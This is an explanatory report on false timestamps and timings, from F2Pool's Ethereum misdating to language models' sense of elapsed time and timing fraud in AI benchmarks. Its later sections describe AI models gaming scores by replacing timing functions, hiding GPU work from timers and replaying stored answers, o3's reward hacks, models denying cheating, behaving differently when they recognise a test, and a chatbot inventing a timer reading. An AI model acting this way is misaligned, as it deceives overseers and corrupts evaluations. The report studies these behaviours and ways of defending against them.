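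According to Yaish and colleagues, F2Pool profited by having fewer of its blocks become uncles. This was milder than the attack in the three theorems, because the pool improved its chances in ties that would have happened anyway. A second miner, whose address begins with 0x99 and ends in e3, used a more aggressive and effective version.

The evidence was public from the start. Anyone could have downloaded the chain in 2020 and counted the gaps between timestamps, but only someone who suspected that the timestamps clustered around the steps in the difficulty rule would have thought to do it. Yaish and colleagues knew where to look because they had first worked out which false timestamp would profit a miner.

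The method also needs many reports from the same party and a good idea of what honest reports would look like. Both were available for Ethereum, because F2Pool dated hundreds of thousands of blocks and other miners' blocks showed the ordinary gaps between timestamps. An overseer who receives one training-compute figure per AI model has far too few numbers for a test like this.

### Did F2Pool cheat?

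F2Pool's co-founder, Chun Wang, answered the accusation on 8 August 2022. Web3 Is Going Just Great reports that Wang appeared to acknowledge the practice but rejected the researchers' description of it as a blatant disregard of the rules. "We respect the *consensus* as is," Wang wrote, and told anyone who disliked the consensus to persuade Tim Beiko, an Ethereum developer, to get it changed. The reply supports the statistical evidence because Wang disputed how the conduct was described without denying that it had happened.

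Wang's position is partly convincing. The only checks on a block are the tests in the participants' software, and F2Pool's blocks passed all of them. The pool also did the extra work that the higher difficulty required, so it never faked a proof of work. And if no participant can tell eight seconds from nine, it is hard to say that a rule against writing eight was ever in force.

But the pool used a tolerance meant for honest clock error to take income from competitors. Ethereum's specification also defined the timestamp as a reasonable reading of the computer's clock, and a pool that writes an earlier time than its clock shows isn't following that definition, even if the software can't reject the block.

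NIST's *CVE-2022-37450 Detail* (2022), an entry in the US government's public database of software flaws, describes the attack as a weakness in geth that attackers exploited from 2020 to 2022. This doesn't settle the matter in the researchers' favour, because the database records faults in software, not whether someone who uses a fault has broken an agreement. The entry also links to Yaish's own article about the attack, so it isn't independent confirmation that the attack took place.

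Much of the dispute is about what counts as a rule. F2Pool followed the rules if they are only the tests in the software, but broke them if they include what each field is supposed to record. Either way, the dates were false and other miners lost fees because of them. Both sides favored changing the protocol. Wang proposed this in answer to critics, and Yaish and colleagues had written a patch for geth that would do it. Appealing to honesty would have achieved little, because F2Pool considered its conduct legitimate.

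### Misdating since the discovery

Ethereum replaced proof of work in September 2022 with a system that has no miners or difficulty to adjust, which ended the attack there. Several smaller currencies, including Ethereum Classic and Ethereum PoW, kept Ethereum's old rules. Yaish and colleagues estimated that together these had about 23 per cent of the computing power that Ethereum's miners once had. By April 2025, three of them had about 14 per cent of Ethereum's peak computing power, according to another count.

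Nakamoto-JJ's post describes a search of about 50,000 blocks for false timestamps. About 30,000 came from Ethereum's last weeks of mining, and 10,000 each came from Ethereum Classic and Ethereum PoW in October 2025. In the blocks of four pools, certain gaps between timestamps were missing or far too common, and the post concludes that all four pools were very probably manipulating timestamps. Two of them mined Ethereum Classic and one mined Ethereum PoW. The fourth mined Ethereum itself in September 2022, a month after Yaish and colleagues published their findings, so exposure alone had not stopped the practice.

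The samples are much smaller than two years of F2Pool's blocks, but they are large enough for this kind of test. A pool with a fifth of the mining power would have about 2,000 blocks in a sample of 10,000, and about 160 of those should have gaps divisible by nine. The post also suggests that the pools were using something close to its own most profitable variant. The evidence for that is weaker, because the absence of these gaps shows that a pool avoided certain timestamps, which more than one strategy could explain.

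## Can a language model tell how long its own work took?

Unlike F2Pool's software, which had the correct time and changed it, a language model that gives a wrong duration usually never had the correct one, because text doesn't show how fast it was written. But an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line, can often work out how long it has been running from the dates and timings in the tools' output.

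### What a model can observe

A model works from a sequence of tokens. The sequence may include today's date, if the company running the model puts it there, and timestamps on messages or files. It doesn't include the model's own speed, the time a request spent waiting for a free chip, or the time a tool took to reply, unless a program adds them.

Garikaparthi's 200 tokens of code take 4 seconds to generate on a chip that produces 50 tokens a second and 20 seconds on one that produces 10. The text is the same in both cases, so a model can't tell which chip it ran on by rereading its answer. Knowing the model's name isn't enough to work out the speed either, since some providers offer one model at several speeds.

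Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, write the relation as

seconds elapsed = number of tokens × seconds per token.

Their token-time hypothesis is that models treat tokens as units of time and infer elapsed time from the length of a text. In the example, each token takes 0.02 seconds on one chip and 0.1 seconds on the other. The formula works best for text that the model writes at a steady speed. It fails for the user's messages, because a person may think for ten minutes before typing one line, or paste in a long document in a second.

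### Estimates without a clock

Garikaparthi tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o and two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, none of which had a clock. The 68 tasks included debugging, summarising and creative writing, and each took between a few seconds and about a minute and a half.

In the first experiment, each model estimated how long a task would take and then did it. A ratio of 1 in the table means the typical estimate was right, and a ratio of 6 means it was six times the actual time. A correlation of 1 means the estimates rose in a straight line with the actual times, and 0 means there was no linear relation. The last column comes from the second experiment.

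| Model | Median ratio of estimate to actual time | Correlation | Counter-intuitive pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 | 2 of 11 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 | 6 of 11 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 | 5 of 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 | 5 of 11 |

Garikaparthi's headline result, that models overestimate how long they take by four to seven times, holds only for the two OpenAI models. The open models' typical estimates were too short and had no reliable relation to the actual times. GPT-5 tended to give longer estimates for longer tasks, but Garikaparthi thinks it had probably learned which kinds of task need long answers, which would produce this pattern without any sense of time.

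In the second experiment, the models had to say which of two tasks would take longer. They were almost always right about random pairs, in which one task often took two to four times as long as the other. Garikaparthi therefore picked 26 pairs that were harder to judge, including 11 in which the task labelled as more difficult took less time. In one of these, a hard programming task took 9.4 seconds and a medium logic puzzle took 10.1. GPT-5 got only 2 of the 11 right, which suggests it was judging by difficulty.

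That evidence is thin. Random guessing would score as badly about 3 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of the four models tested would do so by guessing is about one in eight. In four of the 11 pairs, the durations of the two tasks were also within a second of each other. The good results on random pairs probably matter more to anyone who wants a model to plan its work.

In the third experiment, the models estimated each task's duration after finishing it. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8, and GPT-5 estimated 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19. OLMo3-7B estimated 30 seconds for tasks that had taken 27, but its answers didn't vary with the actual times, so it was right only when a task happened to take about half a minute.

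In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 and GPT-4o each attempted six agent tasks, such as building a web page and repairing a program. GPT-5 completed all six in 41 to 75 seconds. Its estimates beforehand were 6 to 26 times too long, and its estimates afterwards ranged from less than half to 28 times the actual time. GPT-4o failed four of the tasks after running for just over ten minutes on each, and it estimated those runs at "30 seconds" or less.

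Before it started those four tasks, GPT-4o had estimated between 4 and 20 minutes, which was much closer. It may have done worse afterwards because Garikaparthi's question repeated the task and the model's response, which could have led GPT-4o to estimate only how long the response took to write. All four runs also ended within seven seconds of one another, which suggests that a time limit stopped them. If so, the final text may have contained little evidence that the work took ten minutes. The experiment shows that such errors happen, but 12 runs are too few to show how common they are.

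### Text length as a clock

Wang and colleagues asked an easier question and got better results. They showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot replies, one much longer than the other, and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. The instructions said that the same model had written both at a constant speed. The models chose correctly 67 to 92 per cent of the time, and nearly always when the researchers also supplied token counts.

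The researchers then added timestamps, and in the hardest version they altered them so that the longer reply appeared to have taken less time. They also supplied accurate token counts, which pointed to the opposite answer. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with the timestamps.

| Model | Correct from length alone | Correct when timestamps contradict length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 16.3% |
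| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 83.8% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 87.9% | 94.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 91.5% | 99.1% |

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and QwQ-32B, reasoning models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, almost always followed the timestamps. The two smallest models usually chose the longer text.

These results are compatible with Garikaparthi's. If two texts are generated at the same speed, the longer one takes more time, so a model can compare them without knowing the seconds per token. It needs that number to estimate the time in seconds, and it can't get it from the text. Garikaparthi's random pairs fit this explanation, because the models could order tasks of clearly different lengths even though their estimates in seconds were far off.

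The timestamps QwQ-32B followed to reach 99.1 per cent were false. A model that relies on a supplied clock repeats that clock's errors, so anyone who can change the clock can make an otherwise honest model report a false time. In ordinary use, following timestamps is still better than estimating from text length, which can't reflect variations in actual speed.

### Giving a model the time

Giving a model the time helps less than one might expect. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which an agent had already looked something up and the user asked about it again later. A person would check a share price again after an hour, but probably not a published regulation. They compared 18 models' choices about whether to check again with those of human annotators, using 1,864 conversations, each with three different time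 gaps.

Random guessing would score 50 per cent on this measure. Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55, because the agents acted as if no time had passed between messages. With timestamps, no model scored more than 65, and most looked things up more often, even when they didn't need to. Extra training on the human choices greatly improved several small models, so the weakness isn't a fixed limit of the technology.

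Models also struggle with deadlines. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.1 had four, five or six minutes to negotiate a job contract. When they knew only the total time, they reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When each message also stated how much time was left, they reached a deal in 97. When the limit was a number of messages instead of minutes, they reached a deal at least 98 per cent of the time. The agents could evidently negotiate and count messages, which are visible in the text.

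This is a hard test for the token-time hypothesis because the agents were told that each message used up time at 150 words a minute. They could have estimated the remaining time from the transcript. The low success rate suggests that they either didn't do the calculation or didn't act on it. Telling a model its speed may therefore not be enough to make it keep track of time.

A model can also read a clock correctly but fail to use the date in its answer. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, returns to the conversation on 5 June and asks how to plan the evening. Across 940 responses from five models, agents reliably checked the date when they had a clock tool. Some noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, but still told the user to prepare for it. They stopped making this mistake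 when the software gave them an explicit notice that the date of the event had passed.

*Realtime-Bench* (2026) describes a model that did try to take time into account. While playing the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move, but it kept checking its coordinates and wrote 1,501 tokens in 12.52 seconds. At that speed, about 120 tokens a second, it needed to stop before 1,200 tokens to move in time, but it had no way to measure its speed. *Realtime-Bench* attributes 41 per cent of 2,326 failed runs by 12 models to problems with acting in real time.

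### Agents that keep a record

Agents of late 2026 judge how long their work took much more accurately when they have a record of it. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, measuring each run with a timer that the agent could neither see nor change.

To test recall, the researchers took 23 tasks that each agent had finished and asked how long each run had taken, gradually removing the evidence about time. When agents had a tool that gave the elapsed time, their answers were almost exact. When they had only the ordinary record of the session, their answers were still close. Sol was typically wrong by a factor of 1.07, or about four minutes in an hour. Every record the researchers examined contained clues about time, such as a test program's run time of 2.34 seconds or the dates in a list of files. Many agents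 searched their own records for these clues.

When the researchers removed the clues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Missing timestamps may not explain all of the increase, because this version of the record also left out the models' reasoning, which showed how much they had thought. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from a set of difficult science questions. Without those questions, the three agents' typical errors were between 1.4 and 2.0.

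The agents also differed in how willing they were to guess. Without the clues, Astra at first gave no number in 29 of 46 replies, and the researchers had to ask again for a best estimate. Sol gave a number every time and made the largest errors. Astra's refusals are more useful to an overseer than Sol's guesses, since a refusal at least signals that the agent has no basis for a figure.

Forecasts are harder because there is no record to consult yet. Over 222 tasks, each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, but the median run took Fable 13 minutes, Astra 10 and Sol 6. Typical errors ranged from a factor of 2.6 for Fable to 3.8 for Sol. The forecasts did increase roughly in proportion to the actual times, unlike those of the open models in Garikaparthi's experiment, although that experiment used very different tasks. Better agents won't necessarily be better at this kind of planning. *BAGEN*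 (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents to predict how much more of their budget a task would need, and found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between general ability and budget awareness.

A clock helps an agent time its work only from the moment the agent first checks it. In one run, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question. Fable thought for ten minutes before it first checked the time, which it did to keep to the 75 seconds, and it answered after 15 minutes. Fable generally counted from its first clock check, so its count left out the earlier thinking.

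Even a correct duration doesn't show how much work an agent did. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set time, Astra finished within 5 per cent of that time in 63 per cent of runs, compared with 39 per cent for Sol and 4 per cent for Fable. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs they reviewed, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command that made it wait. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko warn against reading these waits as attempts to evade monitoring. The agents had been told to work for the full period, and waiting is one way to fill it when no work seems to be left. By contrast, a Bitcoin proof of work shows that a miner did the computation but not how long it took.

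### Wrong durations as evidence of deceit

A model can also claim to have measured a time it made up. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year* describes a video in which a user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run. ChatGPT invented a time and insisted it had kept track. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "a known issue" and said the voice model couldn't run a timer. When ChatGPT was shown a clip of Altman saying this, it replied that it "definitely" could. It then gave a time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds, even though the user had said the run was over almost as soon as it began.

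The model falsely claimed to have a timer, and a user can't tell from the answer whether one exists. This is worse than a bad estimate because a listener would take the figure for a measurement. The figure still wasn't false in the way F2Pool's dates were, because the model had no correct reading to conceal.

To show that a model lied about a duration, an overseer would need evidence that the model had access to the correct time and deliberately gave a different one. A wrong answer alone is weak evidence, since a model without a clock will often be wrong even when it has nothing to gain. F2Pool's false timestamps always helped F2Pool, whereas GPT-4o's errors went in both directions, making 8-second tasks sound slow and ten-minute failures sound quick.

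Agents that have a full record of their session usually estimate closely how long their work took, so a large error from one is more suspicious. But Su and colleagues' agents had the right date, sometimes wrote down what it implied, and still gave advice that ignored it, even though they had nothing to gain. An overseer who suspects deceit should look for errors that repeatedly favour the agent and disappear when nothing depends on the answer.

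A session's log is better evidence of how long the work took than the model's own report. In a preliminary study of 200 runs in each of two agent programs, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that the number of visible events in a session correlated slightly better with its length than the agent's report did. The correlations were 0.91 for the event count and 0.86 for the report in Anthropic's Claude Code, and 0.52 and 0.48 in OpenAI's Codex. Garikaparthi likewise advises developers to use external timers and records of past runs instead of asking the model.

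Logs can be wrong too. For one group of tasks, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's software dated every submitted file 1 January 1970. They noticed because a common packaging tool rejects files dated before 1980, which caused 14 of 47 submissions to fail to build. A plausible wrong date would not have caused these failures. An agent might also alter a timer it can reach, so the log should be kept somewhere the agent can't write to. That is usually on the provider's computers, so the user has to trust a company that may be charging by the token.

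## Do AI systems falsify timing when a score depends on it?

AI systems have produced false timings when a faster time earned a higher score. The best evidence comes from tasks in which a model writes a program and separate software, called a harness, runs the program, checks its answer and times it. The program often runs on the same computer as the timer and can interfere with the measurement, even though the model doesn't report the time itself.

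This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the intended task. It can happen without intent to deceive, so a count of false timings doesn't show how many were dishonest.

### How a slow program gets a fast time

Many of these tasks ask for a kernel, a small program that does one calculation on a graphics chip (GPU), such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a model to write kernels and scored each one by its speedup:

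speedup = time of the standard version ÷ time of the new kernel.

If the standard version takes 10 milliseconds and the new kernel takes 5, the speedup is 2. If the timer wrongly shows 1 millisecond for the new kernel, the measured speedup rises to 10. Li and colleagues used the measured speedup as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. A false time therefore affects what the model learns as well as its score.

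The most direct way for a program to falsify its time is to replace the function that reports elapsed time, so that the harness receives a small number no matter how long the work took.

A program can also do its work outside the timed interval, without altering the timer. A GPU can run several queues of operations at once, and some harnesses time only the main queue. If a program puts its calculation in another queue, the timer can stop while the GPU is still working. Other programs return a placeholder and do the calculation only when the harness checks the answer, after the timer has stopped.

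Test harnesses run each program many times because single measurements vary. Some programs do the calculation once, save the result and return the saved copy in later runs. The timer is still accurate, but in those runs it measures the time taken to fetch an answer, which is much shorter than the time needed to calculate it.

### How many programs had false times

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) at the chip maker NVIDIA had AI agents write kernels for 235 problems taken from real AI models. Automatic checks and an AI judge flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5 per cent of the total.

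| What the program did | Submissions flagged | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hid work in a queue the timer didn't cover | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returned a stored answer | 67 | 1.6% |
| All kinds, including rarer ones | 589 | 14.5% |

Low precision was the most common problem, but those kernels ran faster by calculating less exactly, so their times weren't false. The next three rows add up to 301 submissions, about 7.4 per cent of the total, if Lin and colleagues counted each submission only once.

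The agents worked in rounds and could build on earlier solutions that had passed the checks, so the submissions weren't independent. The checks may also have missed some false times. The result therefore doesn't show that a model falsifies the time on 7.4 per cent of tasks.

In an early version of CUDA-L1, 82 of 250 kernels (32.8 per cent) ran work in extra queues that the timer did not measure. This produced an overall 18-fold speedup, which Li and colleagues describe as entirely artificial. With corrected timing, the finished system had an average speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42 times.

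Li and colleagues also describe retiming any kernel that appeared more than three times as fast as the standard version. They used another GPU of the same type and accepted the result only if the two measurements differed by less than 10 per cent. This works well for catching accidental errors, such as a GPU that briefly runs fast. It wouldn't expose hidden work, because if the timer misses work on one GPU, it would also miss it on another. Users of the code-sharing site GitHub detected the placeholder trick.

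The problem extends beyond kernels. Shetty and Jain (2025) studied GSO, a benchmark in which a model has to achieve at least 95 per cent of a human expert's speedup on a real software project. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, an account of the same study, reports that on average, 30 per cent of a model's solutions were reward hacks. Hacks that also passed the tests for correct output made up 18 per cent of attempts. Some models stored earlier results, and some deleted features to make the software seem faster.

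Averaging these percentages into a single rate would be misleading because SOL-ExecBench's figures count submissions, many for the same problem, while CUDA-L1's count one kernel for each of 250 tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing, recommends that researchers state what they counted, how many independent runs they made and whether the model could inspect the scoring code.

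### What o3 did in METR's tests

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, found similar behaviour in o3, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Its June 2025 report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast kernel. The program o3 wrote returned a correct answer it had found in the test harness's data and switched off the step that made the timer wait for the GPU to finish, so the harness received the right answer in almost no time.

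An early version of o3 hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, METR's set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run. These figures cover all kinds of reward hacking, so the rate for false times alone would be lower. But *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* identifies the most hackable task as one in which the model had to make a training script run faster.

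METR suggests that o3 hacked RE-Bench more often than HCAST because it could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have put the idea in the model's context. RE-Bench's tasks may also have been harder. Part of the difference could come from how METR looked for hacks. On RE-Bench, it manually inspected unusually high-scoring runs, then every run in three groups of tasks where it had found hacks. On HCAST, people reviewed runs flagged by an AI monitor. When METR tried both methods on another model's runs, each missed hacks that the other found.

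After o3 had proposed one of its hacks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and all ten answers were "no". On some other tasks, o3's responses reliably described its hacks as what the user wanted.

Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR added different instructions to the training-script task and ran each version 20 times. Whether the instructions told o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat or not to reward hack, it still planned a hack in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research with real consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs. METR accepts that o3 may have recognised this scenario as contrived.

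METR also gave the tasks to people, who earned more money for higher scores. It knows of only one person who hacked a task the way the models did. But people had an easier way to cheat because they started their own clocks, so their times were self-reported, like a miner's timestamps. METR mentions in a footnote that on rare occasions people failed to start the clock on time. These late starts could have been honest mistakes, so they are weak evidence about how often people cheat.

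### Could training produce false times without intent?

CUDA-L1's false times could arise without any intent to deceive. During training, the model writes many kernels, and a few put work in a second queue. The timer shows short times for those kernels, so they receive high rewards and the model writes more like them. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that reinforcement learning can lead models to unintended solutions in this way unless developers design the tasks carefully. Legitimate programs sometimes use several queues, so the model could have come across the loophole while optimizing a kernel.

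One submission to SOL-ExecBench is also hard to interpret. It recorded a series of GPU operations so that the program could replay them, but the recording left out the calculation. The first run gave the correct answer, and the later, timed runs did almost no work. Lin and colleagues call this a particularly sophisticated exploit, but a human programmer could do the same thing by accident. Replacing the function that reports elapsed time is much harder to explain as a mistake, because it doesn't help with the calculation.

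*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides experimental evidence that training encourages reward hacking in general. It compares four pairs of models, each an earlier model and a version with further reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of hacking rose in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in coding tests, which resemble the tasks used in training, and 43 per cent in the others. None of these tests scored a program's speed, so the result supports the explanation for false times only indirectly.

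METR's questioning shows that o3 could recognise at least one plan as contrary to the user's wishes. But an answer given afterwards doesn't alone show that o3 considered those wishes while planning. The reasoning o3 wrote before acting is better evidence. In a trial with OpenAI, METR supplied a tool for finding signs of reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 earlier queries. METR then read the reasoning in the 15 cases with the highest scores and in 10 chosen at random from the rest. The flagged cases contained explicit reasoning about hacks that closely matched what o3 had written in its output.

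Training and awareness are compatible explanations, since a model can learn to exploit a score through reinforcement learning and may also be able to recognise that it is doing so. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models with the extra training more often mentioned features of a task that made hacking possible, though the earlier models may have used the same reasoning without writing it down. Because o3 received no reward for a high score in METR's tests, METR treats its hacks as behaviour learned in training and repeated in similar settings.

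METR adds that o3 was open about its methods. A comment in its kernel program explained that when the program could see the correct answer, "we simply return it (no GPU work)". The harness received a false time, but anyone who read the code could have seen why, whereas F2Pool left other miners to discover its false timestamps from two years of data. o3 planned some of its false timings and could tell that the user wouldn't want them, so they were deliberate in that sense, but it made no effort to hide them from a human reader.

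### Newer models

Overseers can't rely on that openness in newer models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). These tasks didn't involve timing, but they show that a model may answer falsely when an overseer asks whether it cheated.

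Instructions not to cheat seem to have more effect than they did on o3. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the prompt. The strictest version, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more when told not to. A ban in the prompt therefore helps but can't replace a secure harness.

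In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published rates of reward hacking for current models, based on 25 scenarios with five repeats of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. The results cover many kinds of hack, including a case where an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was using. The rates show that models differ greatly in how often they exploit a score, but they don't measure how often models falsify times.

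A small experiment from November, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), is more directly about timing. peralice asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to speed up a program. The harness measured only one function, and Fable did an unusual amount of work outside it. peralice had chosen a task with known flaws and raised the target score to make it hard to reach honestly, so the result shows that the behaviour still occurs but not how common it is.

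peralice also tested Fable 5.2 on a trap designed to tempt models into cheating. It took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt said that the environment measured how agents behave. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls the work very tentative. If the result holds up, low rates in published tests could partly reflect models that recognise a test. In some runs, Fable 5.2 also described its solution with numbers that differed from those in its code, which made the cheating look like honest work.

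On benchmarks with stronger defences, attempted exploits can be common even when successful ones are rare. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on very long software projects. In 13.8 per cent of 1,300 runs, the agent did something that resembled an exploit. In 132 runs it submitted work that clearly bypassed the checks, but none of those submissions earned any reward. The audit could find only exploits that left traces, so there may have been more attempts.

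*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used two AI judges to examine 453 kernels that had already passed stricter tests. The judges agreed that six looked suspicious. Four, or 0.9 per cent of the 453, were real hacks, and they relied on fixed sizes or numerical quirks in the test problems, not on false times. This figure leaves out every kernel that failed the tests, so it can't show how many models tried to falsify a time.

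### Keeping the timer out of reach

A program can't alter a timer it can't reach. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, requires the evaluator to control the whole measurement. Its harness rejects a run if the timing functions can no longer be trusted. Lin and colleagues check before and after each run that the program hasn't replaced any of these functions, and they make the timer wait for unfinished work.

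Another defence is to time the complete AI system that uses the kernel. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) installs each new kernel in such a system and measures how long the system takes to respond. If the kernel hides work in another queue, the system still has to wait for the result, so the measured time includes that work. In these tests, kernels written by AI models made the complete systems barely any faster on average. This shows that a fast kernel may be of little use in a complete system, but it doesn't show that CUDA-L1's corrected speedups are false, because the tasks are different.

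A secure timer doesn't prevent a program from replaying a stored answer, because the program really does finish quickly. The test harness has to make the stored answer useless. Lin and colleagues give the program fresh copies of its inputs in a different part of memory for each run, and they check its answers on several random inputs. Gao and colleagues plan to keep 80 of the 100 test cases for each problem secret.

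These defences also exclude some legitimate programs. Lin and colleagues ban the use of several queues because their harness can't reliably distinguish legitimate uses from attempts to hide work. They accept this restriction because most large kernels gain little from extra queues.

A very high speedup calls for a closer look, but it doesn't prove that a time is false. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, used agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to write three kernels. In early runs, one kernel's reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000 because the program was returning stored answers. After the team banned this in the agents' instructions, the finished version had a speedup of about 93. But another kernel had a legitimate speedup of 1,101. It had to pick the 2,048 highest-scoring items from a list, and when the list was shorter than that, it could skip the scoring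 and take everything.

An outside measurement helped confirm the team's results. On the team's own GPU, the kernel with the speedup of 93 ran about twice as fast as an existing expert version. The organisers of a programming contest timed it at 1.71 times as fast. This lower figure still supports the claim that the kernel was a real improvement, and it isn't evidence of cheating, because the conditions may have differed.

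### Comparing times with the hardware limit

A chip's physical limits provide a further check. Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest possible time for each problem from the number of operations it needs and the amount of data it has to move:

shortest time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (data ÷ peak data per second).

Suppose a kernel must do 10¹² operations on a chip that can do at most 10¹⁵ a second. The calculation takes at least 1 millisecond. If the chip must also move 4 gigabytes of data at no more than 8 terabytes a second, the transfer takes at least 0.5 milliseconds. The two can happen at the same time, so the minimum total is 1 millisecond, and a measured time of 0.2 milliseconds needs an explanation.

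Both benchmarks use this limit in their scores. With L for the limit, B for the time of a good existing version and T for the new kernel's time, the formula is

score = (B − L) ÷ ((T − L) + (B − L)).

If L is 50 and B is 100, a kernel that takes 100 scores 0.5 and one that takes 50 scores 1. A reported time of 40 would score 1.25, which should be impossible. Gao and colleagues review any such case because the kernel may have exploited the timer or the researchers may have miscalculated the limit. Lin and colleagues add that their method considers only the size of the data, not its content, so it can miss legitimate shortcuts for simple or repetitive data.

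The limit catches only false times that are too short to be possible. Lin and colleagues found that a kernel can be ten times as fast as the standard version and still take more than ten times as long as the limit. Such a kernel could report a tenth of its real time without going below the limit. Bitcoin's limits on timestamps also miss false times that fall within them.

When an evaluator finds a hack, METR recommends repairing the scoring code instead of penalising the model. A penalty applies only to hacks that a monitor detects, so it can teach the model to use hacks that the monitor misses. Li and colleagues made such a repair by changing their timer to wait for every queue. They could do this because they ran the kernels on their own GPUs, but a regulator who receives a company's figure for training time usually has no timer that it can repair.

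## What do AI companies report about training compute and dates?

A company that reports training compute normally gives an estimate, because it has no meter that counts every operation. The European Union requires companies to report this estimate for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP. California imposes duties on developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP but doesn't require them to publish their compute figures, and New York will apply similar rules from January 2027. Near a threshold, a small difference in the estimate can change a company's duties.

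### Two ways to estimate training compute

The European Commission enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two common methods for estimating training compute.

One method uses the size of the model and the amount of training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

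Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how the parameter should change takes about four more. In one of the Commission's examples, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

This formula is meant for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so an outsider who puts the total number of parameters into the formula will get a figure that is too high.

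The other method uses the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40 per cent utilisation. Thirty days is 2,592,000 seconds, so the total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. With two days less, or slightly lower utilisation, it would be below.

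| Duration | Utilisation | Training compute | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 40% | 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP | yes |
| 28 days | 40% | 9.68 × 10²⁴ FLOP | no |
| 30 days | 35% | 9.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP | no |

An outsider might learn from sales records or news reports how many chips a company has and of what type. The duration of training and the utilisation of the chips are much harder to find out, because the evidence is in the company's own logs. Utilisation also changes during training because chips sometimes fail or wait for data, so even the company has to calculate an average.

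The two methods can give different totals for the same training run. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The method based on how busy the chips were includes this repeated work, but the one based on model size doesn't. The Commission lets companies leave the repeated work out.

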